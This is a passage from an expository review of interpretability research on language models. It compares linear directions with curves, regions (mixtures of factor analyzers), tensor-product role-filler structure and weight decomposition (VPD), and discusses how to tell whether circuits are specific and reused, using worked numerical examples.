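The curve has an advantage over a line because a dot product with points on the curve can peak at a particular count, such as 42. If the activation for a count c were c times some fixed vector, its dot product with any other vector would only rise or only fall as c grew. Attention heads compare positions by dot products, and Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the two numbers differ by a certain amount, which lets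 the head detect that the end of the line is near. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would also allow this, but would use far more dimensions.

Two interventions confirmed that the curve affects the model's predictions. In the first, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain the curve, which greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the second, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

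### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Both of these studies depended on knowing what to look for, or at least on recognising a circle when it appeared. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the whole activation space into regions automatically, using a statistical model from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analyzers, or MFA. It describes an activation x in a given region as

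x = μ + Wz + ε

Here μ is the region's centre. The columns of the matrix W, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in that region mostly vary. z gives an activation's position along these directions, and ε is noise. Each region has its own μ and W. The loadings can be rotated among themselves without changing the model's predictions, so only the subspace they span has a definite meaning.

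Each region is a Gaussian cloud, stretched along its loadings. If p(x | k) is the density of region k at x, and π(k) is the share of activations that belong to region k, then the probability that x belongs to it is

R(k) = π(k) p(x | k) / [sum of π(j) p(x | j) over all regions j]

Training adjusts the centres, loadings, noise and shares to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

In an invented two-dimensional example, region A contains legal text and region B contains cookery text. The regions are equally common, each has one loading, and the noise has a variance of 1 in both coordinates. A loading adds the square of each entry to the variance of that coordinate, so a loading of (2, 0) raises the variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 5. The new activation is x = (5, 1.5).

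| | Region A (legal) | Region B (cookery) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (2, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Loading | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Variance of each coordinate | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 |
| Offset of x from the centre | (3, 0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |
| Ordinary distance | 3.04 | 2.06 |
| Squared offsets divided by variances | 9/5 + 0.25/1 = 2.05 | 4/1 + 0.25/5 = 4.05 |

The activation x is closer to the cookery centre, but legal texts vary much more horizontally than cookery texts do. A Gaussian's density is proportional to e^(−d/2), where d is the number in the last row, so x is e^((4.05 − 2.05)/2) = e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under region A. The probability that x belongs to region A is 2.7 / 3.7 = 0.73.

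Within region A, the best estimate of the coordinate is z = (2 × 3) / (1 + 2²) = 1.2. A value of 1.5 would match the horizontal offset exactly, but the estimate is lower because, under the model, noise accounts for some of that offset. Adding 1.2 times the loading to the centre gives (2, 1) + 1.2 × (2, 0) = (4.4, 1), which leaves (0.6, 0.5) as noise. A horizontal offset of 3 is therefore ordinary variation in legal text but would be very unusual in cookery text, whereas along a global direction the same displacement has the same meaning everywhere.

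### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each MFA had ten loadings per region and used 100 million training activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others covered a theme such as film genres. Moving an activation towards the centre of the film region promoted words like "thriller" and "comedy", and separate loadings promoted words about fantasy, television and detective stories.

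A concept often spans several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Emotions, for instance, formed a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Larger MFAs had more narrow regions, much as larger SAEs split their features. The researcher's choice of size therefore affects what counts as one region, and neither an MFA nor an SAE provides a canonical list of concepts.

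The team also compared how much of each decomposition people could interpret. For 50 activations per method, interpretable parts made up 96% of the total length of the vectors in an MFA's decomposition, against 29% for SAEs. However, the criteria for the two methods differed. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its published automatic label fitted the context, and such labels are often poor. An MFA's offset counted if annotators judged that the activation's neighbours within the region shared a concept. An MFA's decomposition also has only two parts to judge, the centre and the offset, and the offset combines ten coordinates.

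With 32,000 regions, MFAs reconstructed activations with lower error than SAEs at two of the four layers and higher error at the other two, although the paper's text says that SAEs always did better. Each region has one centre and ten loadings, so the MFAs had 352,000 vectors, compared with 65,000 features in Gemma's SAE and 131,000 in Llama's. MFAs also fit badly when an activation is unlike anything in the training text, which matters if the aim is to catch unusual behaviour.

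### Localisation and steering

The localisation tests come from a public benchmark. A method has to find the part of an activation that carries one variable, such as the continent a city is in, so that replacing this part changes the model's answers about that variable but not about others. In the multiple-choice task, the variable is the position of the correct option. The table gives accuracy at the best layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) selects individual coordinates and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace, both using labelled examples.

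| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
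| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five, and it beats DAS on both continent tasks. However, for this comparison Shafran and colleagues trained smaller MFAs than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions, and trained them on the benchmark's own training prompts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. They also used labels to choose which parts of the MFA to replace, as the benchmark does for SAEs.

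A control experiment makes it harder to credit this result to regions. A single factor analyzer, with one centre and one set of loadings for the whole space, matched the MFA on continent, language and country, so regions added nothing on six of the eight tasks. On multiple choice, the single analyzer scored only about 35% in both models, so regions clearly helped there. But PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the MFA on Llama. The benchmark gives much stronger evidence for using subspaces instead of SAE features than for using many regions instead of one.

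For steering, the team moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

They compared 250 randomly chosen regions with 250 randomly chosen SAE features at each layer, rating the output for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. On Gemma, MFAs had about twice the median score of SAEs. On Llama, they scored about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting and ReFT-r1, the trained direction from *AxBench*, both did better than MFAs. In a smaller test on Gemma, adding a region's centre as a direction, instead of moving the activation towards it, roughly halved the MFA's score, from 0.24 to 0.124.

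Moving an activation halfway to a centre also erases half of its original content. The test could hardly detect this loss, because every prompt was just "I think that", which contains no instruction that could be lost. The team also took its scoring method from *AxBench* but left out the rating for following instructions.

### How defenders of directions reply

Directions can still describe a curve if there are enough of them to cover it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten sparse features cover the whole curve of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Because of this overlap, two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths show where on the curve the activation lies. Together, the ten features closely reconstruct the 150 average activations. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that features and curves are two descriptions of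 the same thing. They found the features first, which led them to the curve. Engels and colleagues likewise found their circles by grouping SAE features.

Describing a curve as a list of separate features makes the explanation longer. One rotation of the curve becomes a large set of connections between individual features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. An SAE's dictionary also doesn't record that ten of its features belong together. But the researchers could find the curve only because they knew how to arrange the activations by count. Nobody knows how to arrange activations by, say, degree of sarcasm, and in such cases a list of features may be the best description available.

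MFAs are also closer to direction-based methods than their name suggests. Shafran and colleagues show that an MFA, like an SAE, reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of vectors from one large dictionary, which in an MFA consists of centres and loadings. The two methods combine these vectors differently, because in an MFA a region's loadings contribute only to the extent that the activation belongs to that region.

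The other reply is that one direction may be enough for control, whatever the full representation looks like. The best support comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026), which derived refusal directions from eleven sets of prompts, covering harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Stronger steering made it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportion whichever direction was used. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

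Overlap probably explains some of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other. Later layers may connect the nearly perpendicular pairs, as in the neuron example. Joad and colleagues also found some sparse features shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind.

Without the direction for harmful requests, the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. One direction was enough to increase refusal, but it did not account for all of it. A developer can therefore use a single direction to adjust a behaviour, but an auditor cannot rely on one to establish that the behaviour is gone.

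### What would decide between them

We need more controls like the single factor analyzer to resolve this dispute. If activation regions matter, many regions should outperform one subspace of the same rank, trained on the same data, across a wide range of concepts. So far they have done so on one task.

Researchers could also add a loading from one region to activations in another. If directions have only local meaning, the loading should lose its effect or do something different there. If it has the same effect everywhere, it is a global direction that the MFA happened to find locally. Shafran and colleagues report that loadings often promote their usual words even when the activation starts outside the region. This favours global directions, but they give only examples and did not measure how often it happens.

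The tests for curves that Gupta and colleagues ran on weekdays would be more informative on a continuous concept such as colour, which they leave to future work. If the model represents colour continuously, ordinary text should produce some activations between red and yellow. Moving an activation to that position in an early layer should also make the model behave as if the text had mentioned orange. If the model instead jumps from red to yellow at some point along the way, a few separate directions would describe its use of colour better than a curve.

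## What nonlinear components can represent that directions cannot

Circles, curves and clusters are shapes activations form at one layer. Between layers, a model also has to compute new concepts from old ones, and a network region can do this in ways no single direction can. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

### Exactly one of two

Negation in short reviews gives an example of exclusive-or. Let a be 1 if a phrase contains "not" and b be 1 if its adjective is negative, with each 0 otherwise. "Good" (0, 0) and "not bad" (1, 1) are favourable, while "not good" (1, 0) and "bad" (0, 1) are unfavourable. A phrase is therefore unfavourable when exactly one of a and b is 1.

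Suppose an activation consists of just these two numbers. The reading along any direction is w₁a + w₂b. To detect unfavourable phrases, this reading has to be above some threshold t for "not good" and "bad", but not for the other two phrases:

- "good": 0 ≤ t
- "not good": w₁ > t
- "bad": w₂ > t
- "not bad": w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out looking for readings *below* a threshold. A difference of means fails too, because the favourable and unfavourable phrases have the same average activation, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is zero.

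Two neurons are enough to solve the problem. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and the network can compute

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

| Phrase | a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

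The activations of the two neurons form a new vector, in which the direction (1, −2) gives the answer exactly. A researcher who studied only this vector would correctly report that the model encodes "unfavourable" as a direction, although a nonlinear component computed it. The linear representation hypothesis is about how a model represents a concept, not how the model computes it, so claims about directions and claims about network regions can both be true of the same behaviour.

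Whether a probe can detect a concept at a given layer depends on which products and thresholds the model has computed by then. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab, so if an earlier layer has added the product ab to the residual stream, a single direction is enough to represent exclusive-or. The example therefore doesn't show that a probe would fail to detect a particular concept in a real model.

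### Gates and products

The gated neurons of Llama and Qwen can compute such a product almost directly, because each multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If the gate's reading is 10a and the input's reading is b, the neuron's activation is within 0.01% of 10ab. The neuron can then write −0.2 times its activation to a stream that already contains a + b, which gives approximately a + b − 2ab, the exclusive-or of a and b. Attention also relies on products of queries and keys.

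Products could solve a problem that sums cannot. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. The model has to record which word is the subject and which is the object. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether language models do this by multiplication. They call the word a filler and its position a role, and use a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 1990:

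representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector for a filler, and each r is the vector for a role. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing the product of each entry of f with each entry of r. The matrix W and the offset b then turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the same length as the model's vectors.

In an invented example, cats is (1, 2), dogs is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). With cats as subject and dogs as object, the summed table has the columns (4, 3) and (−2, 1). Swapping the animals gives (4, 3) and (2, −1). The first column is the sum of the two word vectors, which is the same for both sentences, so only the second column differs. Adding the two columns and halving the result recovers the subject, which is (1, 2), or cats, in the original sentence and (3, 1), or dogs, in the swapped one.

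McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to activations from seven language models. They tested it in most detail on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the activations for the varying part of each prompt with vectors calculated from the formula. With roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

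The researchers also edited parts of the representation. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" in its object role and added the one for "polite" in its subject role. The model should then behave as if the economists, rather than the tourists, were polite. Edits that moved adjectives worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Editing only a word's token was usually enough to change the word, but changing its role worked much less well unless the researchers edited other tokens too. The model apparently spreads information about structure over many positions.

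Because these edits only add and subtract vectors, they could also work if the model had a separate direction for each combination, such as one for "polite describing the subject" and another for "polite describing the object". McCoy and colleagues tested this by refitting the formula without certain combinations. The data might include "scientist" as an object, for example, but never as a subject. If each combination had its own unrelated direction, the fitted data would not help predict the missing ones. The formula predicted them well above chance in nearly every case except arithmetic.

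Directions still describe each combination correctly, but the multiplicative formula is shorter and also describes how the directions are related. One experiment used lists drawn from 300 nouns, with 12 possible positions. Representing every combination of noun and position separately would take 3,600 directions, whereas the formula needs 312 vectors and one shared transformation.

The evidence concerns the form of the representation, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network computes a tensor product. Other schemes for combining roles and fillers are special cases of the same formula. The researchers also had to propose the roles themselves, and they used sentences and problems built from templates, so a model's representation of ordinary prose may be less tidy.

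### Describing the function inside a region

If the interesting step is nonlinear, researchers need a way to describe that step, beyond describing its result. Each feature in a transcoder can write only multiples of one fixed vector. A mixture of linear transforms uses larger pieces. Each piece is a matrix M with its own gate g, and only a few gates are open on any input:

output = g₁(x) M₁x + g₂(x) M₂x + …

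Because the matrix acts on the input, a piece's output can change in direction as well as in length. This suits the role-filler formula, in which each role acts like its own matrix on the filler's vector. It also suits exclusive-or, which needs only two pieces. One is always on and computes a + b. The other switches on only when a + b is above 1.5 and computes −(a + b), which cancels the first piece's output for "not bad".

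That account of exclusive-or gives the right answers, but it doesn't describe how the two ReLU neurons compute them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to both transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms. Both methods replace the network's functions with ones of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the network's weights. That in turn makes it hard to plan a precise edit to those weights, or to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar text.

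### Splitting the weights

Their alternative, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Goodfire and its collaborators. It splits the network's weight matrices into simpler pieces and leaves the nonlinearities as they are. Each matrix W becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder Δ:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads its input along V and writes along U. If V is (1, 1) and U is (2, −1), an input of (1, 2) gives a reading of 3, and the subcomponent writes (6, −3). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

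VPD also trains a second network to give every subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token. If g is 0, researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and if g is 1, it has to stay. VPD tests these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask m, any number from g to 1, and comparing the model's output with the original.

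The exclusive-or network shows why partial removal matters. Its first matrix is a single rank-one piece that computes a + b and passes the result to both neurons. For "not bad", the sum is 2 and the output is 0. Removing the piece completely makes the sum 0 and leaves the output at 0, so complete removal doesn't reveal the piece's effect. A mask of 0.5 makes the sum 1 and changes the output to 1, which shows that the output depends on the piece.

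Every *combination* of removals must also preserve the output. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so VPD should count both as important. Since nobody can test every combination, training uses random masks together with adversarial ones, which an optimiser adjusts to change the output as much as possible.

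The training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the most damaging masks the optimiser finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | high causal importance values |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
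| Delta-L2 | a large remainder Δ |

The frequency loss discourages VPD from merging unrelated functions into one subcomponent. Ignoring a constant factor, a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens adds n × log₂(1 + n) to the loss. One that is fully important on three tokens adds 3 × 2 = 6, while three subcomponents that are each fully important on one token add a total of 3.

### VPD on a small language model

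Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 had some causal importance at any one token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on but the remainders left out, and 2.94 with only the causally important subcomponents. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the sparse version performs considerably worse. It also doesn't withstand sustained adversarial attack. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 40.2 after 320 steps, compared with 67.2 when all the matrices are set to zero.

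When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, by all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders to copy each layer's activations. When they matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it still did better than the transcoders on objectives it had not been trained on.

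VPD's advantage on feature splitting is clearer. When the number of available subcomponents ranged from half to four times the original, VPD used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 of them, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. VPD can also decompose attention. In the layer studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent had weights in more than one head, which suggests that whole heads are the wrong unit for some of what attention does.

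The adversarial masks also cast doubt on very small circuits. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched without adversarial masks and found a circuit of six subcomponents. Some carry information about gender from "princess", and others respond to "lost" and promote pronouns. This circuit raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could partly restore the subcomponents outside the circuit. A search with adversarial masks found a circuit of 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the worst masks.

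The six subcomponents are enough to produce the right word, but the model's actual computation involves many others, some of which presumably suppress rival predictions. Not all 150 necessarily belong in the explanation, because an adversary can combine traces of interference in circuits the model isn't using. The researchers therefore don't want complete robustness, but they have no settled rule for how much to require.

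VPD's output is also easier to read than to reason with, because VPD preserves the nonlinear functions inside a region but leaves researchers to explain them. The graphs connecting its subcomponents use gradients, which summarise each interaction in one number for one prompt. In the exclusive-or network, such a graph would show that the sum affects the answer, but not that the answer rises and then falls as the sum grows. Bushnaq and colleagues have done only preliminary work on how subcomponents interact at the nonlinearities.

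### The non-linear representation dilemma

The drawback of allowing nonlinearity into an explanation is that a flexible enough method can find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

The test requires an alignment map, a reversible function that translates an activation into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, translates both activations, copies the variable's coordinates from one to the other, translates the result back and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Most researchers allow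 only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
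4. The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The first four assumptions are mild for a large language model, and the fifth only requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes. Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and pick an activation that makes the network give that answer. Since the map computes the answer, the network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer.

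Their experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one, a small network judged whether the items were equal in both of two pairs or in neither, which is exclusive-or with the answers reversed. With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, the network matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every layer, so the results no longer showed where the variables were. An untrained copy of the network also matched the algorithm more than 80% of the time.

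The other main experiment used indirect object identification, the missing-name task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, Pythia-410M matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began, although the model only started to master the task at around step 3,000. With linear maps, the match became good only as the model learned the task.

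This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model represents nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the model from a perfect score.

### Limits on the map, and new cases

Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They offer no principled way to strike that balance, and note that the same problem was never solved for probes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation more strictly, allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector.

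Another remedy is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, apparently because the map had learned about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to keep nonlinear explanations, because it provides a way to reject bad ones without rejecting them all.

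*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds its reply on this point. It accepts the theorem, and even that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that every such match explains anything. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation is good to the extent that it predicts such cases, and a map made to fit one set of inputs will not predict them.

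The paper also suggests, less convincingly, that the contorted maps are too hard to learn in practice. In the equality experiment, the maps were too hard to learn for only one of three algorithms, and the maps for the name task were learned almost perfectly.

The role-filler evidence does well when judged by new cases. The formula has a restricted form, some choices of roles fit badly even with more adjustable numbers, and the fitted version predicts combinations that were not used to fit it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a trivial solution much like the one in the theorem, in which a decomposition has a separate component for every input and marks only that one as important. VPD guards against this with random and adversarial masks, which would ruin such a decomposition's output by switching on components meant for other inputs. This protection is limited by the decomposition's robustness,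 which fails somewhere between 20 and 160 steps of attack.

### Linear maps can mislead too

The danger remains even when the maps are linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one variable. One direction separates the inputs and the other steers the output, but the model never uses the first to set the second.

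Suppose an activation has a reading g for gender, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a reading n for number. The model outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive, regardless of g. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1. Now define the coordinates u = g and w = n − 2g, so that g = u and n = w + 2u. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and w = 1. Changing u to the woman's value, 1, while keeping w fixed gives n = 1 + 2 = 3, and the model switches to "are". It looks as though the model makes verbs plural after "woman", which no competent model of English does.

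The same thing happened in Pythia-1b. The researchers trained maps that rotate the activation and then linearly transform just two coordinates, and with these maps they found a strong effect of the subject's gender on the verb's number. The effect was weaker and less consistent with maps that only rotate, though the researchers prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

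That variable is implausible, but a trained map also found one that researchers had taken seriously. If a model doing two-digit addition holds a "carry the one" variable, changing it should turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. The map produced this change in Llama 3.1 8B, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing two random dimensions. The geometry also looked wrong, because activations with and without a carry differed along one direction while the answer changed along a perpendicular one.

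For real subject-verb agreement, the researchers found that the direction separating singular from plural subjects was closely aligned with the direction that changed the verb. Checking for this alignment, and for damage after removing the supposed variable, would catch cases like the carry. Neither check is conclusive, because a model can compensate for a missing part, and in the refusal example two perpendicular directions interacted in a later layer.

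## Do finer parts isolate a behaviour better?

If a researcher has found the part of a model that adds numbers, removing it should make the model worse at addition. But this test alone proves little, because removing an important part makes a model worse at almost everything. The part should also matter more for addition than for other tasks, such as answering science questions, and the model should use the same part for different sums, such as 27 + 64 and 12 + 35. Li and Subramani measured both properties in coarse circuits, made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and in fine circuits, made of MLP neurons.

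### Reuse, necessity and specificity

The researchers tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the missing-name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every unit's effect on the answer and kept the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits.

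Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, which contains the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, E, F} and {A, C, G, H}. The task circuit is then {A, B, C}. It contains 3/4 of the first circuit and 2/4 of each of the others, so reuse is 58%.

Necessity compares ablating the task circuit with ablating random units of the same number and type:

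necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Suppose accuracy is normally 80%, but falls to 60% without the random units and to 20% without the circuit. Necessity is then (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.5.

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. In the same example, ablating the task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points. Suppose ablating the other circuits lowers it by 50, 55, 60, 60 and 65 points. The average drop is then 58 points and the gap is only 2, so the circuit is clearly necessary for its task but hardly specific to it.

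Li and Subramani ranked the units with two attribution methods, EAP-IG (attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (the linearised method Arora and colleagues used).

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
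| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Coarse circuits recur across examples, but ablating one task's circuit hurts that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit does. RelP's gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were about 13 points. The neuron circuits are much more specific, but very few of their neurons recur. Even 4% recurrence is well above chance, since if every circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in 500 of 1,000 circuits.

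The results under mean ablation rule out one explanation of the specificity of Li and Subramani's neurons, that they all supply a nearly constant signal the answer depends on. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the logit difference by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal and apparently carried no information about any particular city. Mean ablation preserves such a signal, so if Li and Subramani's neurons were all of this kind, their gaps should have vanished, but the gaps grew.

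### How much each ablation removes

The coarse circuits fail partly because they are so large. With EAP-IG, an average example's circuit contained at least 60% of the model's MLP blocks on every task, and over 90% on addition. In Gemma 2 2B, the task circuit for addition consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Ablating most of a model's MLPs would probably ruin any task, so a gap near zero is unsurprising. The circuits' size also leaves too few blocks outside them for a properly matched random control.

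The neuron circuits for the same model contain 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total. A single MLP block contains 9,216, so any circuit that includes a whole block is more than four times as large as the average neuron circuit. The comparison therefore varies the size of the ablation as well as the granularity.

Another of Li and Subramani's tests is less open to this objection. They took the components that appeared in every example of one task, removed any that were also in a second task's circuit, and ablated the rest. For every task except addition, this hurt other tasks about as much as the task in question, or more. When they ablated the components left for addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So coarse parts can isolate a behaviour, but in this experiment they did so for only one task in six.

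Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, provide cleaner evidence that finer parts can isolate a behaviour better. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs that needed one rule or several. In one model, they ablated the small units that appeared in the circuit for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy fell on multi-rule proofs and mostly held up on single-rule proofs. However, they had forced most of the model's weights to be zero during training, which tends to make circuits smaller and easier to separate.

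### Why so few neurons recur

Low reuse across a task's examples is weaker evidence than it seems against using neurons to locate a behaviour, because the examples differ in content. A neuron that responds to volcanoes should appear in the circuit for a science question about volcanoes but not in the circuit for one about photosynthesis. Yet a neuron counts as part of the task circuit only if it appears in the circuits for at least half of the science questions.

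The missing-name task supports this reading. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, no doubt partly because the circuit excludes the attention heads that account for much of GPT-2 small's performance on this task. But Li and Subramani got the same result in Gemma 2 2B with sparse features from the residual stream. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each example's own top 10% of features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next.

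Sparse features otherwise showed the same trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks tested.

Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, with 226 features on average, and ablating them did similar damage. Much of the size difference comes from how the researchers selected units. Only features that differ between a prompt and its paired prompt receive a score, so the top 10% was taken from 10,700 to 31,100 features, compared with 239,616 neurons. The SAEs also failed to capture up to 53% of the variance at some layers, and the researchers left this error in place during ablation. These results come from one model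 and one family of SAEs, whose features are not a canonical set.

### Two methods, two circuits

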